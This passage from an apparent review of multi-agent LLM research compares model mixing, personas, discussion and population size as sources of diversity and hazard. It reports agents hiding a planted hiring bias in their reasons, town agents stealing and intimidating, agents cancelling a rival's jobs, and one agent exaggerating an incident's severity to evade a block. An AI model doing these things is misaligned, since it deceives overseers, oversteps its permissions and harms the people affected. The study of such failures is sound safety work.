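All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions in the first set. Even methods that weighted the models by their known accuracy recovered at most 11 per cent of what the panel had lost through correlated errors. Mixing models therefore protects against choosing a poor one when it is unclear which is best, but using the best model alone will usually give more accurate answers.

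But accuracy is an indirect guide to hazards. Adding a weak model may lower a team's accuracy while producing a failure that the strong model never would. Open-ended simulations also rarely have a correct answer, so researchers are tempted to measure diversity from the text alone. Yang and colleagues propose such a measure, K*, which converts each agent's output into a vector and estimates how many distinct directions the vectors cover. If all outputs are nearly identical, K* is close to 1.

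The paper's own results show that K* cannot replace a measurement of errors, because agents can write very differently and still make the same mistakes. On one science test where agents voted, mixing models raised K* from 1.20 to 1.25 and accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. Giving one model different personas raised K* more, to 1.35, but raised accuracy by only 0.2 points.

### Teams that keep their blind spots

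*Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of agents that discuss their work, and found that mixing models did not prevent the failures it looked for. The teams wrote code, screened job applicants and reviewed scientific papers. In each round, every agent gave a score and its reasons, and all agents received the results before the next round. Each case ran for five rounds, and the researchers repeated the whole experiment ten times with new seeds.

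| | Coding | Hiring | Peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 280 unfinished programs designed to invite security flaws | 200 matched pairs of a job and a résumé, each résumé in 40 versions | 1,950 papers submitted to a 2025 machine-learning conference |
| Agents that score | Four reviewers, for security, efficiency, correctness and readability | Four evaluators, for expertise, experience, impact and readiness | Three reviewers: a pragmatist, a theorist and an empiricist |
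| Score | 1 to 5, readiness for use | 1 to 5, fit for the job | 1 to 10, reject to accept |
| Other agents | One that writes and revises the code | None | One that summarises the reviews and one that replies as the author |

The 40 versions of each résumé differed only in clues to the applicant's gender and ethnicity, such as hobbies, languages and volunteer work. A fair panel should therefore give all 40 the same score.

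The researchers used three measures of *homogenization*, the tendency of agents to become alike. Let r̄ₜ be the average score in round t:

- *Conformity*: the variance of the agents' scores falls from one round to the next.
- *Polarization*: r̄ₜ moves closer to the nearer end of the scale.
- *Inertia*: |r̄ₜ₊₂ − r̄ₜ₊₁| is smaller than |r̄ₜ₊₁ − r̄ₜ|, so the average changes less and less.

For example, all three measures are present if four code reviewers give scores of 2, 3, 4 and 4, then 3, 4, 4 and 5, then 4, 4, 4 and 5. The variance falls from 0.69 to 0.50 to 0.19. The average rises from 3.25 to 4 to 4.25, approaching the top of the scale in shrinking steps.

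Most teams behaved this way. The variance typically fell by half or more, and the last change in the average was less than about a fifth of the first. The average moved towards an extreme by up to half a point. But a team that works well would produce the same pattern, because reviewers who notice the code improving will agree more, give higher scores and eventually stop changing them. The evidence of harm therefore has to come from what the teams produced.

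In coding, review reduced the total number of security flaws by up to 50 per cent, as measured by CodeQL, a program that scans code for known types of flaw. Ganesh and colleagues then looked only at code that the reviewers had given an average score of 3 or more, since the whole team had missed any flaws in that code. Some types of flaw persisted there or became more common with each round, including one that lets an attacker send a website's visitors to another address. Several of these types recurred across models, so one attack might work against programs written by unrelated teams.

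Part of that growth occurs because more flawed code passes the threshold as reviewers become more generous, even if the code itself is no worse. Ganesh and colleagues attribute the growth both to reviewers' overconfidence and to new flaws in the code. A team can halve the total number of flaws and still approve more code with a particular flaw, an increase that can't be seen from the total alone.

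In the hiring simulation, the researchers told one evaluator to favour some groups over others and to hide this in the reasons it gave. They removed the instruction after two rounds, but by then the bias had spread to the other evaluators, and it remained in their scores to the end. A biased agent had more influence in early rounds than in late ones.

In peer review, the gap between the average scores of different research areas widened over the rounds, and the same areas gained or lost with every model. This is weaker evidence of harm, because papers in some areas may have been better. But a review system in which discussion alone widens this gap should at least be compared with human reviewers.

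Ganesh and colleagues tested two remedies. Repeating each case with new seeds changed the scores and the wording of the code, but the same failures recurred. Mixing models did no better in any of 16 combinations. The teams still accumulated particular flaws, spread the planted bias and widened the gaps between research areas.

Only the hiring teams mixed models among the agents that gave the scores. In the coding teams, one model wrote the code and all four reviewers ran on a second. In peer review, all three reviewers shared a model, and the summariser and the author ran on two others. The coding and peer-review results therefore show that a panel running on one model keeps its blind spots when a different model does the work it judges. They provide little evidence about panels whose members run on different models.

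The hiring teams used mixed panels, but bias still spread within them. It entered through one agent and reached the others through that agent's scores and reasons. Mixing models makes a common cause of failure less likely, but this failure did not have one. Stopping the spread would require a change in communication, such as collecting every evaluator's score before sharing any of them.

These findings are consistent with those of Yang and colleagues. Mixing models can raise average accuracy by correcting errors that only one model makes, while leaving the errors that all the models share. Shared errors matter most for safety because no model in the team will detect them.

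### Rotating models across personas

If agents on one model attract more attention than agents on another, the cause could be the models or the agents' personas. Roytburg and Ippolito separated these two effects in their simulated social network by rotating the models, so that the same personas ran on different models in different runs.

Running a simulation twice, with two models swapping persona sets between runs, separates the effect of the model from the effect of the personas. Suppose the first model has an advantage of m comments per post over the second, and persona set A has an advantage of p over set B. The first model leads by m + p when it has set A and by m − p after the swap. The average of the two leads is m, and half their difference is p. If the leads are 5 comments and 1 comment, the model accounts for 3 comments and the personas for 2. A researcher who ran only the first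 assignment would see a lead of 5 and could not tell how much of it came from the model and how much from the personas.

Rotating models among sets of personas also works with more models, but it takes more runs. There are 24 ways to assign four models to four sets of personas, and the forty-agent runs covered 12 of them for each seed. If a model suits some personas better than others, rotation gives its average advantage across them.

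The study covered five open models and 214 runs. Posts by agents on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b attracted the most comments in most runs, and those by agents on Mistral's Magistral Small usually attracted the fewest. When the same persona ran on Magistral instead of gpt-oss, its comments per post fell from 11.5 to 8.9.

To find out who was commenting on whom, Roytburg and Ippolito compared the share of comments that agents on model X made on posts by agents on model Y with the share expected if everyone chose at random:

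H = observed share / expected share − 1

With four groups of ten agents, each group should direct about 6.4 per cent of all comments to each of the other groups. An H of +0.5 means 50 per cent more than that. Averaged over the commenting models, H for gpt-oss was +0.48 in the three-model runs and +0.93 in the four-model runs. For Magistral, it was −0.25 and −0.70.

They also calculated how much of the variation in comments per post was explained by an agent's base model and how much by its persona.

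| Models | Agents | Runs | Explained by base model | Explained by persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 100 | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| 3 | 30 | 90 | 15.6% | 7.0% |
| 4 | 40 | 24 | 31.7% | 5.6% |

When the researchers used the base model to predict results for agents left out of the calculation, the figures were close to those in the table, at 7, 15 and 32 per cent. Predictions from persona were worse, and in the four-model runs they were less accurate than guessing the average.

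Roytburg and Ippolito conclude that a model's influence grows as more models join the network. The table does not establish this, because the number of agents also rose, from 20 to 40, and the choice of models changed. All 24 of the four-model runs used the same four models, including both gpt-oss and Magistral, the most and least attractive. Only one of the ten possible pairs and three of the ten possible trios contain both. A mix that always includes the two extremes will naturally show larger differences between models.

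The researchers' checks suggest that the share explained by base model depends heavily on which models are included. Leaving GLM-4 out of the two-model runs lowered it from 10.2 to 2.3 per cent, while leaving out Magistral instead raised it to 25.2 per cent. A fairer test would keep the number of agents at 40 and compare the four-model runs with every pair and trio drawn from the same four models.

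The result also depends on the rules of the network. The program temporarily stopped a model's agents from posting whenever they had written over five percentage points more than their fair share of posts. In test runs without this rule, GLM-4 agents wrote 74 to 83 per cent of all posts. In one three-model mix, removing the rule meant that GLM-4 received the most attention, and H for gpt-oss fell from +0.27 to −0.52. The rule helps measure how attractive each post is, but it also suppresses a hazard that might arise in a real network, where one model could post so much that it crowds out the rest. The preference for gpt-oss also vanished when every agent saw posts in the same order.

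The agents were never told which model had written a post, so they must have responded to the text. A simple classifier identified the model behind a post or comment 92 per cent of the time, and 90 per cent for personas it had not seen. Posts from gpt-oss were full of technical phrases such as "audit trail", while those from GLM-4 often contained compliments such as "beautifully captures". Once the analysis included writing style and length, the base model added almost nothing.

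This pattern could not have appeared in a network running on one model, because no agent would have had another model's posts to prefer. The safety concern is that whoever controls the most attractive model gains influence over agents running on all the others. The five models were small, with 20 to 32 billion parameters, and it is not known whether the leading commercial models differ as much in their appeal.

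### One mixed town

Roytburg and Ippolito's agents could only read and write, but those in Emergence World, a town simulation by Akkil and colleagues, could also vote, pay, steal, fight and burn down buildings. Besides its four single-model towns, Emergence World had a mixed one with two agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6, two on GPT-5-mini, three on Grok 4.1 Fast and three on Gemini 3 Flash. Every town had the same roles, rules and starting resources.

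| Town | Survivors | Crimes | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 of 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini | 10 of 10 | 683 | Moderate activity with real disagreement |
| Grok | 0, all dead within about four days | 183 | A few proposals before the collapse |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, all dead within seven days | 2 | Proposals but no votes |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 237 or 352 | The most activity, with votes almost evenly split |

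The researchers' paper and Akkil and colleagues' blog post give different figures for the mixed town, and neither explains the difference. The town's rules encouraged some of the violence. Agents needed "influence", and their instructions listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to gain it, while warning that violence was a crime.

Akkil and colleagues argue that the agents changed one another's behaviour, an effect they call *normative drift*. The blog post makes the stronger claim, that Claude agents "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" when they lived among other models. The paper gives the crime rates behind it, as a percentage of all actions:

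| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% |

The Claude figure represents three crimes in 8,168 actions, all committed by Kade, one of the two Claude agents. Kade's role was to take risks that others avoid. An agent with the same role and model committed no crimes in the all-Claude town, so the other models in the mixed town may have influenced Kade, but three acts by one agent in one run could also be chance.

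Grok's tenfold drop is more striking. Akkil and colleagues attribute it to the restraining influence of a mostly law-abiding population, but there are other possible explanations. One attack may have provoked the next in the all-Grok town, whose record covers only four days. The mixed town also had three Grok agents in three particular roles, whereas the all-Grok figure averages over ten roles.

The three Gemini agents in the mixed town had crime rates of 7.8, 3.1 and 0.6 per cent, so either roles matter or agents vary a great deal for other reasons. That spread is far larger than the difference between 5.3 and 4.2 per cent that the paper presents as a modest effect of the surrounding population. Two of the three agents, a resource strategist and a behaviour analyst, committed 91 per cent of the crimes the paper counted in the town.

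Unlike Roytburg and Ippolito, Akkil and colleagues did not rotate the models among roles. They used only one of the 25,200 ways to divide ten roles among four models in those proportions. Comparing each agent in the mixed town with the agent in the same role in the town that used only its model would partly separate the effect of the model from that of the role, but would not remove the effect of chance.

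The paper also notes that crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off, and suggests that the agents may have developed some restraint. The blog post gives the simpler explanation that seven of the ten agents had died by then.

All of these figures come from one representative run per town. Repeat runs produced the same broad outcomes, but even five matching runs of a town would show, at 95 per cent confidence, only that the outcome occurs in at least 55 per cent of runs. A single run does not measure how much crime rates vary by chance, so a change from 5.3 to 4.2 per cent may be due to chance. Akkil and colleagues accept these limits, describing their results as illustrations and making no causal claims about the models.

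Even one run shows that a mixed town can behave unlike any single-model town. Its agents explored the most widely and had the most active economy, but most of them died. None of the four single-model towns had this combination of outcomes, and averaging their results would not have predicted it.

To test whether agents influence one another, a researcher can keep one agent the same and change its neighbours. For example, a Claude agent with Kade's role could live among nine Claude agents in 50 runs and among nine Gemini agents in another 50. A difference in its crime rate would be an effect of its neighbours. But the agent might not have learned bad habits from them, since an agent that loses its money to thieves may steal to survive. The researcher could run the town again with silent, scripted neighbours that commit the same thefts, to see how much of the change comes from circumstances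 and how much from what the other agents say.

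## Varying prompts, personas, tools and information on one model

A designer cannot always add a second base model, because the system under test may run on only one or because other models may cost too much. The designer can still vary everything around the model, including the instructions, personas, tools and information each agent gets. Whether this produces a varied population depends on what needs to vary.

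Agents can differ in their wording, their decisions or their failures. Ten agents that approve the same dangerous plan in ten different styles differ only in wording. If four of them reject it, their decisions differ. If every agent approves some dangerous plans, but not the same ones, their failures differ. Harm comes from what agents do, so a search for hazards needs variety in decisions and failures. Wording matters only when it changes what another agent does, as it did on Roytburg and Ippolito's social network, where one model's style attracted more comments.

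Wording is also the easiest of these to vary, so it can make a population look more diverse than it is. In the long conversations between models in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), the vocabulary kept growing while the range of meanings levelled off. Sampling the same model again also adds little variety in failures. Li and Hai (2026) found in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* that repeated answers from one model had nearly identical errors.

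### Personas compared with people

The usual way to vary one model is to give each agent a persona. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, tested this on eight models with 1,144 personas, each built from 26 attributes such as age, country, political leaning and hobbies. The agents completed a personality questionnaire of 44 statements, rated 131 moral scenarios and introduced themselves in their own words. The researchers also had questionnaire answers from 2,058 people in the United States.

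Each completed questionnaire is a point in a 44-dimensional space, so the simulated and human populations are two clouds of points. The researchers compared them on three measures. *Coverage* is the share of people with at least one simulated agent close by, where "close" depends on how near that person's nearest fellow respondents are. *Clustering* is about 0.5 when points are scattered irregularly and approaches 1 when they form tight clumps. *Complexity* estimates the number of independent directions in which answers vary around a typical point.

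| Population | Coverage | Clustering | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B (Llama retrained for role-play) | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her (a role-play model) | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

No model came close to people on all three measures, a failure that Xiao and colleagues call *persona collapse*. Most of the simulated populations formed a few clumps near the middle of the human range and left its edges empty, which is a serious gap when searching for hazards that start with an unusual agent. MiniMax-M2-Her's agents looked varied on the last two measures, but nearly all of them fell outside the human range. They also followed their personas poorly, so much of their variety is probably random.

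Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 raised the models' coverage only slowly, and coverage stayed well below the human level. Retraining Llama for role-play made its population narrower.

The collapse also depends on the task. CoSER-Llama-8B gave the neutral answer to 84 per cent of the personality questions but used the widest range of ratings of any model on the moral scenarios. Qwen3-4B had the best coverage on personality, but all 1,144 of its personas gave the same rating on 17 of the 131 moral scenarios. A designer therefore has to measure variety on the decisions being simulated.

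On the moral scenarios, the political leaning of the persona in the prompt explained at most 0.5 per cent of the variation in any model's ratings. But there were no human ratings for comparison, and political leaning may not matter much to people on some of these scenarios.

Models that followed their personas closely had a different problem, which was that they exaggerated them. Agents assigned a high level of a trait differed from those assigned a low level by more than six standard deviations. Differences between groups of people are usually below half a standard deviation, but those groups weren't selected by their scores. A fairer comparison is between the top and bottom thirds of people ranked on a trait, who would differ by about four standard deviations. The gap for Qwen3-32B was still much larger, at 13.7, which suggests that its agents were caricatures.

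### Five countries on one model

Unlike Xiao and colleagues, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested leading commercial models in *Beyond Alignment*, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. They gave five agents the identities of typical people from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand, ran all five on one model, and asked them 223 questions from the World Values Survey. They repeated this with 18 models.

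If two agents give answers xₖ and yₖ to question k, and Δₖ is the largest possible gap on that question, the distance between the agents is

D = 100 × √[Σ(xₖ − yₖ)² / ΣΔₖ²]

On questions with four ordered answers, two agents have a distance of 33 if their answers are always one step apart and 100 if they always choose opposite ends. The *value diversity* of a population is the average distance over all pairs of agents.

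The real answers from the five countries had a value diversity of 44.1. The models' scores ranged from 20.4 for Qwen2.5-32B to 36.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with GPT-5.4 at 25.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 28.4. Random variation alone produced scores of 7 to 15, so some of the models' diversity was due to chance. Newer models in a family were rarely the most diverse.

The researchers also calculated the score for all 1.89 million ways of assigning one of the 18 models to each of the five countries. The most diverse mixture beat the best single model by 1.65 points, about a fifth of the gap between that model's score and the human score. When agents on one model saw one another's answers and answered again, diversity fell by 1.3 points on average, and it did not recover over five rounds.

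The human score may be too high a target because it compares each country's most common answer, which can make similar countries look different. If 51 per cent of people agree with a statement in one country and 49 per cent in another, the two countries count as disagreeing even though their people answered almost identically. This could explain part of the models' shortfall.

Testing personas one at a time would not reveal the shortfall in diversity. Across the 18 models, how closely agents matched their own country's answers was almost uncorrelated with the group's diversity (−0.12). A population can be fairly accurate about each country and still be too uniform if every agent's answers lean towards the same middle position.

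Xu and colleagues also had groups of five agents on Claude Opus 4.7 vote on public projects, with each agent choosing four of 13. Agents representing the five cultures with the lowest value diversity, from a pool of 19, concentrated their votes on a few projects, while those representing the most diverse five spread theirs more widely. The groups also differed in which cultures they represented, so the difference in voting may not be due to diversity itself.

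### Evidence that roles help

Begin and colleagues' prediction market provides the best evidence for varying prompts. Giving distinct roles to agents on one model cut their error correlation from 0.60 to 0.44, with no measured loss of accuracy. By the formula for the effective number of agents, ten agents on one model were equivalent to 1.6 independent agents without roles and 2.0 with them. Ten agents on ten different models were equivalent to only 2.2.

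This result concerns failures, which neither persona study measured, and it doesn't contradict those studies. Begin and colleagues compared agents with roles to agents without them, whereas the persona studies compared agents to people. A population with personas can be more varied than a set of copies and still much less varied than a human population. It is unclear how far the gain extends beyond that market.

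A program can also supply the variety directly. Agents that answer separately give the same default answer, so *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) recommends having the model describe how answers are spread across a population and then assigning each agent a place in that spread. The method suits surveys better than searches for hazards, because a realistic spread of survey answers carried over only weakly into behaviour, and a designer can't assign a type of behaviour that nobody has thought of.

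### Variety lost in discussion

Agents that start out different may become more alike. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) measured how much variety agents lose by talking to one another and how much they would lose without talking. In each run, 25 agents using the same small model discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or a country's political direction for ten rounds. Each agent had a role, such as nurse or accountant, and an assigned opinion. Twelve started on each side and one was neutral. A separate model rated every reply on a scale from −1 to +1, and its ratings were within one step of a human reader's 92.5 per cent of the time.

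For every group run, the researchers also ran the same agents alone. The first round was identical in both versions. After that, solo agents read only their own previous reply, while grouped agents also read their neighbours' replies, so any extra loss of variety in the group comes from interaction.

The researchers used three networks. In the fully connected one, each agent read all 24 others. In the *small-world* network, agents read about six others, mostly their neighbours on a ring, with a few links across it. The third network had two communities, with most links inside each community, and agents read six or seven others. The variance of opinions started at 0.573 in every condition.

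| Condition | Variance after ten rounds | Average loss | Variance lost beyond solo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.324 | 44% | – |
| Small world | 0.165 | 70% | 0.159 |
| Two communities | 0.097 | 82% | 0.227 |
| Fully connected | 0.075 | 86% | 0.249 |

Even in the fully connected network, half of the loss in variance would have occurred without any discussion. When agents worked alone, the loss happened almost entirely in the second round. The prompts may have caused some of it, since only the first prompt told agents to match the strength of their wording to their assigned opinion.

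Groups ended with less variety than the same agents working alone in 98 of 108 runs. In 53 runs, every agent that still held an opinion was on the same side. The average distance from neutral rose from 0.70 to 0.78 in groups but fell to 0.60 among agents working alone. The groups therefore didn't settle on a compromise, since an evenly divided population that averaged its opinions would have ended near neutral.

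The effect of the network is less certain. Only the fully connected and small-world networks produced clearly different results, and agents in the fully connected network read four times as many others as those in the small-world network. The difference in results was no longer statistically significant when Fadel and colleagues used the agents' self-declared opinions.

The researchers then tried to slow the loss with three strategies:

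- *Private Anchor* has each agent write a private reply as well as a public one, and tells it to rely on its own view.
- *Order-Balanced Memory-Reinforced Debate* hides names, merges repeated arguments and brings back arguments for a side that has nearly vanished. Each agent answers twice, with the two sides in opposite orders, and normally changes its opinion only if both answers move the same way. Agents that stop changing hear from a devil's advocate.
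- *Role-Grounding Reasoning* has each agent first write a sentence about the concerns of its role and then reason from it.

| Strategy | Average round by which half the variance was gone | Variance after ten rounds | Runs classed as one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 0.113 | 53 of 108 |
| Private Anchor, public replies | 3.9 | 0.179 | 46 of 108 |
| Order-Balanced Debate | 4.0 | 0.226 | 5 of 108 |
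| Role-Grounding Reasoning | 3.6 | 0.187 | 47 of 108 |

The delay averaged about one round for Private Anchor and Order-Balanced Debate and 0.8 of a round for Role-Grounding Reasoning. These averages exclude runs that never lost half their variance (17 to 24 under each strategy and three with no strategy), so they somewhat understate the benefit. Order-Balanced Debate did best, but its groups still ended with less variety than agents working alone. Its rules also make it harder for an agent to change its opinion, which would preserve variety even if the agents were not thinking more independently.

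Private Anchor delayed convergence only in the agents' public replies. Their private replies lost half their variance by round 2.9 on average, about as early as with no strategy. Role-Grounding Reasoning mostly changed the agents' wording. A classifier could identify an agent's role from its text 74 per cent of the time, up from 18 per cent, but runs where roles became easier to recognise did not reliably keep more variety of opinion.

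The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and discussed questions with no correct answer, so the experiment measured opinions rather than failures. Over 60 per cent of the groups' total loss occurred by the second round, which is another reason to collect every agent's judgement before sharing any.

### Leaders and larger groups

Roles can also reduce variety if they give one agent authority over the others. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of three DeepSeek-V3 agents discuss a research topic and write one proposal, 50 times for each of 20 topics. They measured variety with the *Vendi score*, which estimates the effective number of distinct ideas. For 50 proposals, it ranges from 1 if they are all identical to 50 if they are all completely different.

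At temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0, groups of senior researchers without a leader scored about 3.4 per topic, and groups with a leader scored about 2.8. The leader assigned each collaborator a direction in the first round. Collaborators opened a turn by agreeing with an earlier speaker in about 61 per cent of sessions, and by pushing back in fewer than 1 per cent. Seniority alone doesn't seem to be the cause, because in groups without a leader, senior agents' ideas were at least as varied as junior agents' ideas.

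The size of the effect is uncertain because two of the paper's tables conflict on the results at temperature 0.7, the setting used in most of the study. One table gives 3.09 for groups without a leader and 2.29 for groups with one. The other implies only 1.66 for groups without a leader, which would reverse the result.

Increasing the group from three agents to seven raised the average score per topic by only 7 per cent, from 3.09 to 3.32. Chen and colleagues emphasise that the score divided by the number of agents fell from 1.03 to 0.47, but most of this decline comes from dividing by a larger number, because a group of seven still writes only one proposal per session.

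### Tools, permissions and private information

Prompts and personas change how an agent is likely to behave. Tools and permissions change what it can do, and private information changes what it can know, so varying these can create or remove hazards that rewording a prompt or persona could not.

Suppose a company has two agents on the same model, with the same prompt telling them to deal with incoming invoices. Both can read the mailbox and write to each other, but only one can make payments. If a forged invoice fools that agent, the company loses money. The other agent cannot send a payment itself, however badly the prompt is worded, so the immediate result of fooling it is a mistaken message.

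The paying agent might doubt the invoice but pay it once the other agent reports having checked it, so a fraudster can get the company's money by deceiving an agent that can't make payments. If both agents had the payment tool, each might pay the same genuine bill.

Different tools do not make the agents' judgement independent. Suppose each of two agents accepts 5 per cent of forged invoices, and the company pays only if both accept. If their errors were independent, 0.25 per cent of forgeries would get through, but with an error correlation of 0.7, 3.6 per cent would. The second approval would then stop less than a third of the forgeries that one agent alone would accept.

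Private information could make the second check more useful. If only the reading agent can see a supplier's past account numbers, it can catch forgeries that the paying agent cannot. But the reading agent has to pass that information on, and the paying agent has to use it. In Anthropic's experiments, groups of agents on most models usually failed to do this. Private information can also leak. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) found that assistants serving several people with different access rights violated privacy more often as interactions went on.

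A record of messages is not enough to detect such hazards, because the same conversation may or may not end in a payment. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) recommends recording separately which messages arrive, which authorisations pass, what agents propose and what their tools carry out.

Few studies vary only the tools or permissions of agents in a population. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) comes close, but its main experiment holds both fixed and varies how the prompt presents them. Two agents on the same model were each responsible for finishing their own software release before a deadline, but each had permission to cancel or restart the other's jobs. Kanchi varied whether the prompt listed interference among the available actions, whether it stated the payoff, and whether agents were rewarded for beating each other. The table shows how many of 52 runs included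 interference when agents were rewarded for beating each other.

| Interference in the prompt | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Listed | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Listed, with its payoff | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The agents had the same permissions in every row. Permission made interference possible, but the prompt largely determined whether it happened. A designer who gave agents this permission but never listed the action would have seen no interference and might have concluded that the permission was safe. The model also mattered. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never interfered in 100 runs of a version in which older models interfered nine times out of ten.

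Kanchi also tested software that blocks the interference. In a second environment, two agents handled security incidents and competed for a shared slot that went to the more severe incident. Blocking each agent from changing the other's incident cut avoidable missed deadlines from about 15 in 40 runs to at most one. But an agent could still delay the other by exaggerating the severity of its own incident, which it was allowed to edit, and the software did not detect this.

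## How results change with the number of agents

A population can behave differently as it grows, even if every agent keeps the same base model, prompt and tools. A *finite-size effect* is a result that holds at one population size and changes or disappears at another. The term comes from physics, where a handful of atoms can behave differently from a large piece of the same material. It differs from the ceiling on the effective number of agents, which only limits how much an average improves as a designer adds agents.

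When some of the agents are harmful, "scaling up" can mean three different experiments:

| Question | Smaller population | Larger population |
|---|---|---|
| Do ordinary agents behave differently in a larger group? | 100 agents, none harmful | 1,000 agents, none harmful |
| Does the same proportion of harmful agents do more damage? | 100 agents, 5 harmful | 1,000 agents, 50 harmful |
| Do the same few harmful agents do more damage? | 100 agents, 5 harmful | 1,000 agents, 5 harmful |

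The effect of adding agents can depend on whether the proportion of harmful agents or their number is held fixed. In the financial society of *WolfSociety*, growth made collapse more likely when the proportion was fixed, but weakened the harmful agents' effect when their number was fixed. A claim that larger populations are more dangerous is therefore hard to interpret unless it states what was held fixed.

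### A game with two words

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of ordinary agents. Its agents play the *naming game*, which researchers use to study how conventions form. In each encounter, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. The agents are told to maximise their own points, but they aren't told how many other agents there are or asked to agree as a group. A run ends when 98 per cent of recent encounters are matches, or after 1,000 rounds of N encounters each.

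The researchers used 11 word pairs, such as "her" and "his", and four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, a Qwen model. All agents in a run used the same model. To simulate large populations, they stored each model's answer probabilities for every possible memory and sampled from those instead of calling the model.

They then compared two kinds of bias. An agent's individual bias is its preference before it has met anyone. The collective bias is the share of 1,000 runs in which the group settled on each word. In groups of 24, interaction changed individual bias in three ways:

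- *Amplified*: with "American" and "Mexican", agents leaned towards "Mexican", and groups settled on it more often than that lean alone would suggest.
- *Created*: with "White" and "African", agents had almost no preference, but groups favoured "African".
- *Reversed*: with "straight" and "gay", agents leaned towards "straight", but groups favoured "gay".

In the standard theory of the game, each agent has a fixed bias, and the group can only amplify that bias. Groups of language-model agents can produce other effects because each agent's choices also depend on what it remembers. The effect also varies by model. Groups running QwQ or Phi settled on "her", and groups running GPT-4o or Llama settled on "his", although single agents on all four models had nearly the same preference.

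None of these outcomes is a hazard in itself. Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" for a gap between what agents prefer alone and what the group chooses, whether or not the choice conflicts with human values. But the game shows how this gap depends on the number of agents. The table gives the results for GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African". The last column gives the number of runs a researcher would need for a 95 per cent chance of seeing "White" win at least once.

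| Agents | Runs that settled on "African" | Runs needed to see "White" win |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% | 6 |
| 10 | 72.0% | 10 |
| 100 | 98.1% | 157 |
| 1,000 | 100%, after rounding | At least 598 |

Suppose the hazard were "White" winning. It would probably appear in ten runs with ten agents, but almost certainly not in ten runs with 1,000. An outcome that is common in small simulations can therefore disappear in large ones. If a company deploys hundreds of separate ten-agent teams, one simulation of all the agents together would miss what more than a quarter of the teams might do.

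Small simulations can also miss outcomes that appear in larger ones. Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more. With the other word pairs "old"/"young" and "less"/"more", small Llama groups reached agreement but large ones often failed to.

In every case where the group could agree, all runs ended on the same word once the group exceeded a certain size. That threshold was two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for QwQ with "Black" and "White". So even in a game this simple, no single population size is large enough to be safe for every model and task.

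### Why large groups become predictable

In a group of three agents, one chance match puts the same word into two of the three memories, and the group may never move away from that word. In a group of 1,000, one match affects only two memories, and chance matches for one word mostly cancel those for the other, which leaves the agents' systematic tendency to move towards one word.

Flint and colleagues describe this limit with a *mean-field* equation, which treats the population as infinitely large and follows only the proportion of agents in each state. With two words and up to five remembered encounters, an agent's memory can take 1,365 forms. If xₖ is the share of agents with memory k, then

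dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j)

The first term counts agents that had memory k before their latest encounter updated it. The second term counts agents that have memory k afterwards. The product xᵢxⱼ is the chance that an agent with memory i meets one with memory j, and Pₖ(i, j) is the chance that the first agent then has memory k. The equation has no randomness, so the same starting point always leads to the same end.

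A population can end in full agreement on either word, but that agreement may not be stable. For some word pairs, agreement on the less favoured word is unstable, so a small disturbance pushes the population away from it. For others, both kinds of agreement are stable, and the starting point determines which one the population reaches. A population with empty memories then ends up agreeing on the favoured word, because it starts in that word's *basin of attraction*, the set of starting points that lead there. With "less" and "more", neither kind of agreement is stable for Llama, which explains why large Llama groups stay mixed.

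When both end states are stable, the claim that large groups always choose the favoured word holds only for groups that start with empty memories. A large group that already agrees on the other word will keep using it. To find out whether a deployed population could get stuck in a bad convention, researchers have to start some runs with agents that already share that convention.

The study covers choices between two words in populations where every agent runs the same model, and none of the models is newer than early 2025. When the researchers let agents add short reasons for their choices, bias still appeared and grew with population size, but they did not establish whether groups can also reverse a preference in that setting.

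### When agents meet only their neighbours

In the naming game above, any agent can meet any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) applied the same stored choices to networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. In 40 of 42 combinations of model and word pair, the same word won most runs on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o, and the table shows one of them.

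| Agents | Anyone can meet anyone | Each agent has four fixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | "She" wins 95% | "He" wins 71% |
| 10,000 | "She" wins 100% | "He" wins 95% |
| 100,000 | "She" wins 100% | "He" wins 100% |

As the population grows, the results in each column become more certain, but they move in opposite directions. Adding agents removes the effect of luck but not the effect of a wrong assumption about who meets whom, and it can make a wrong answer look more reliable.

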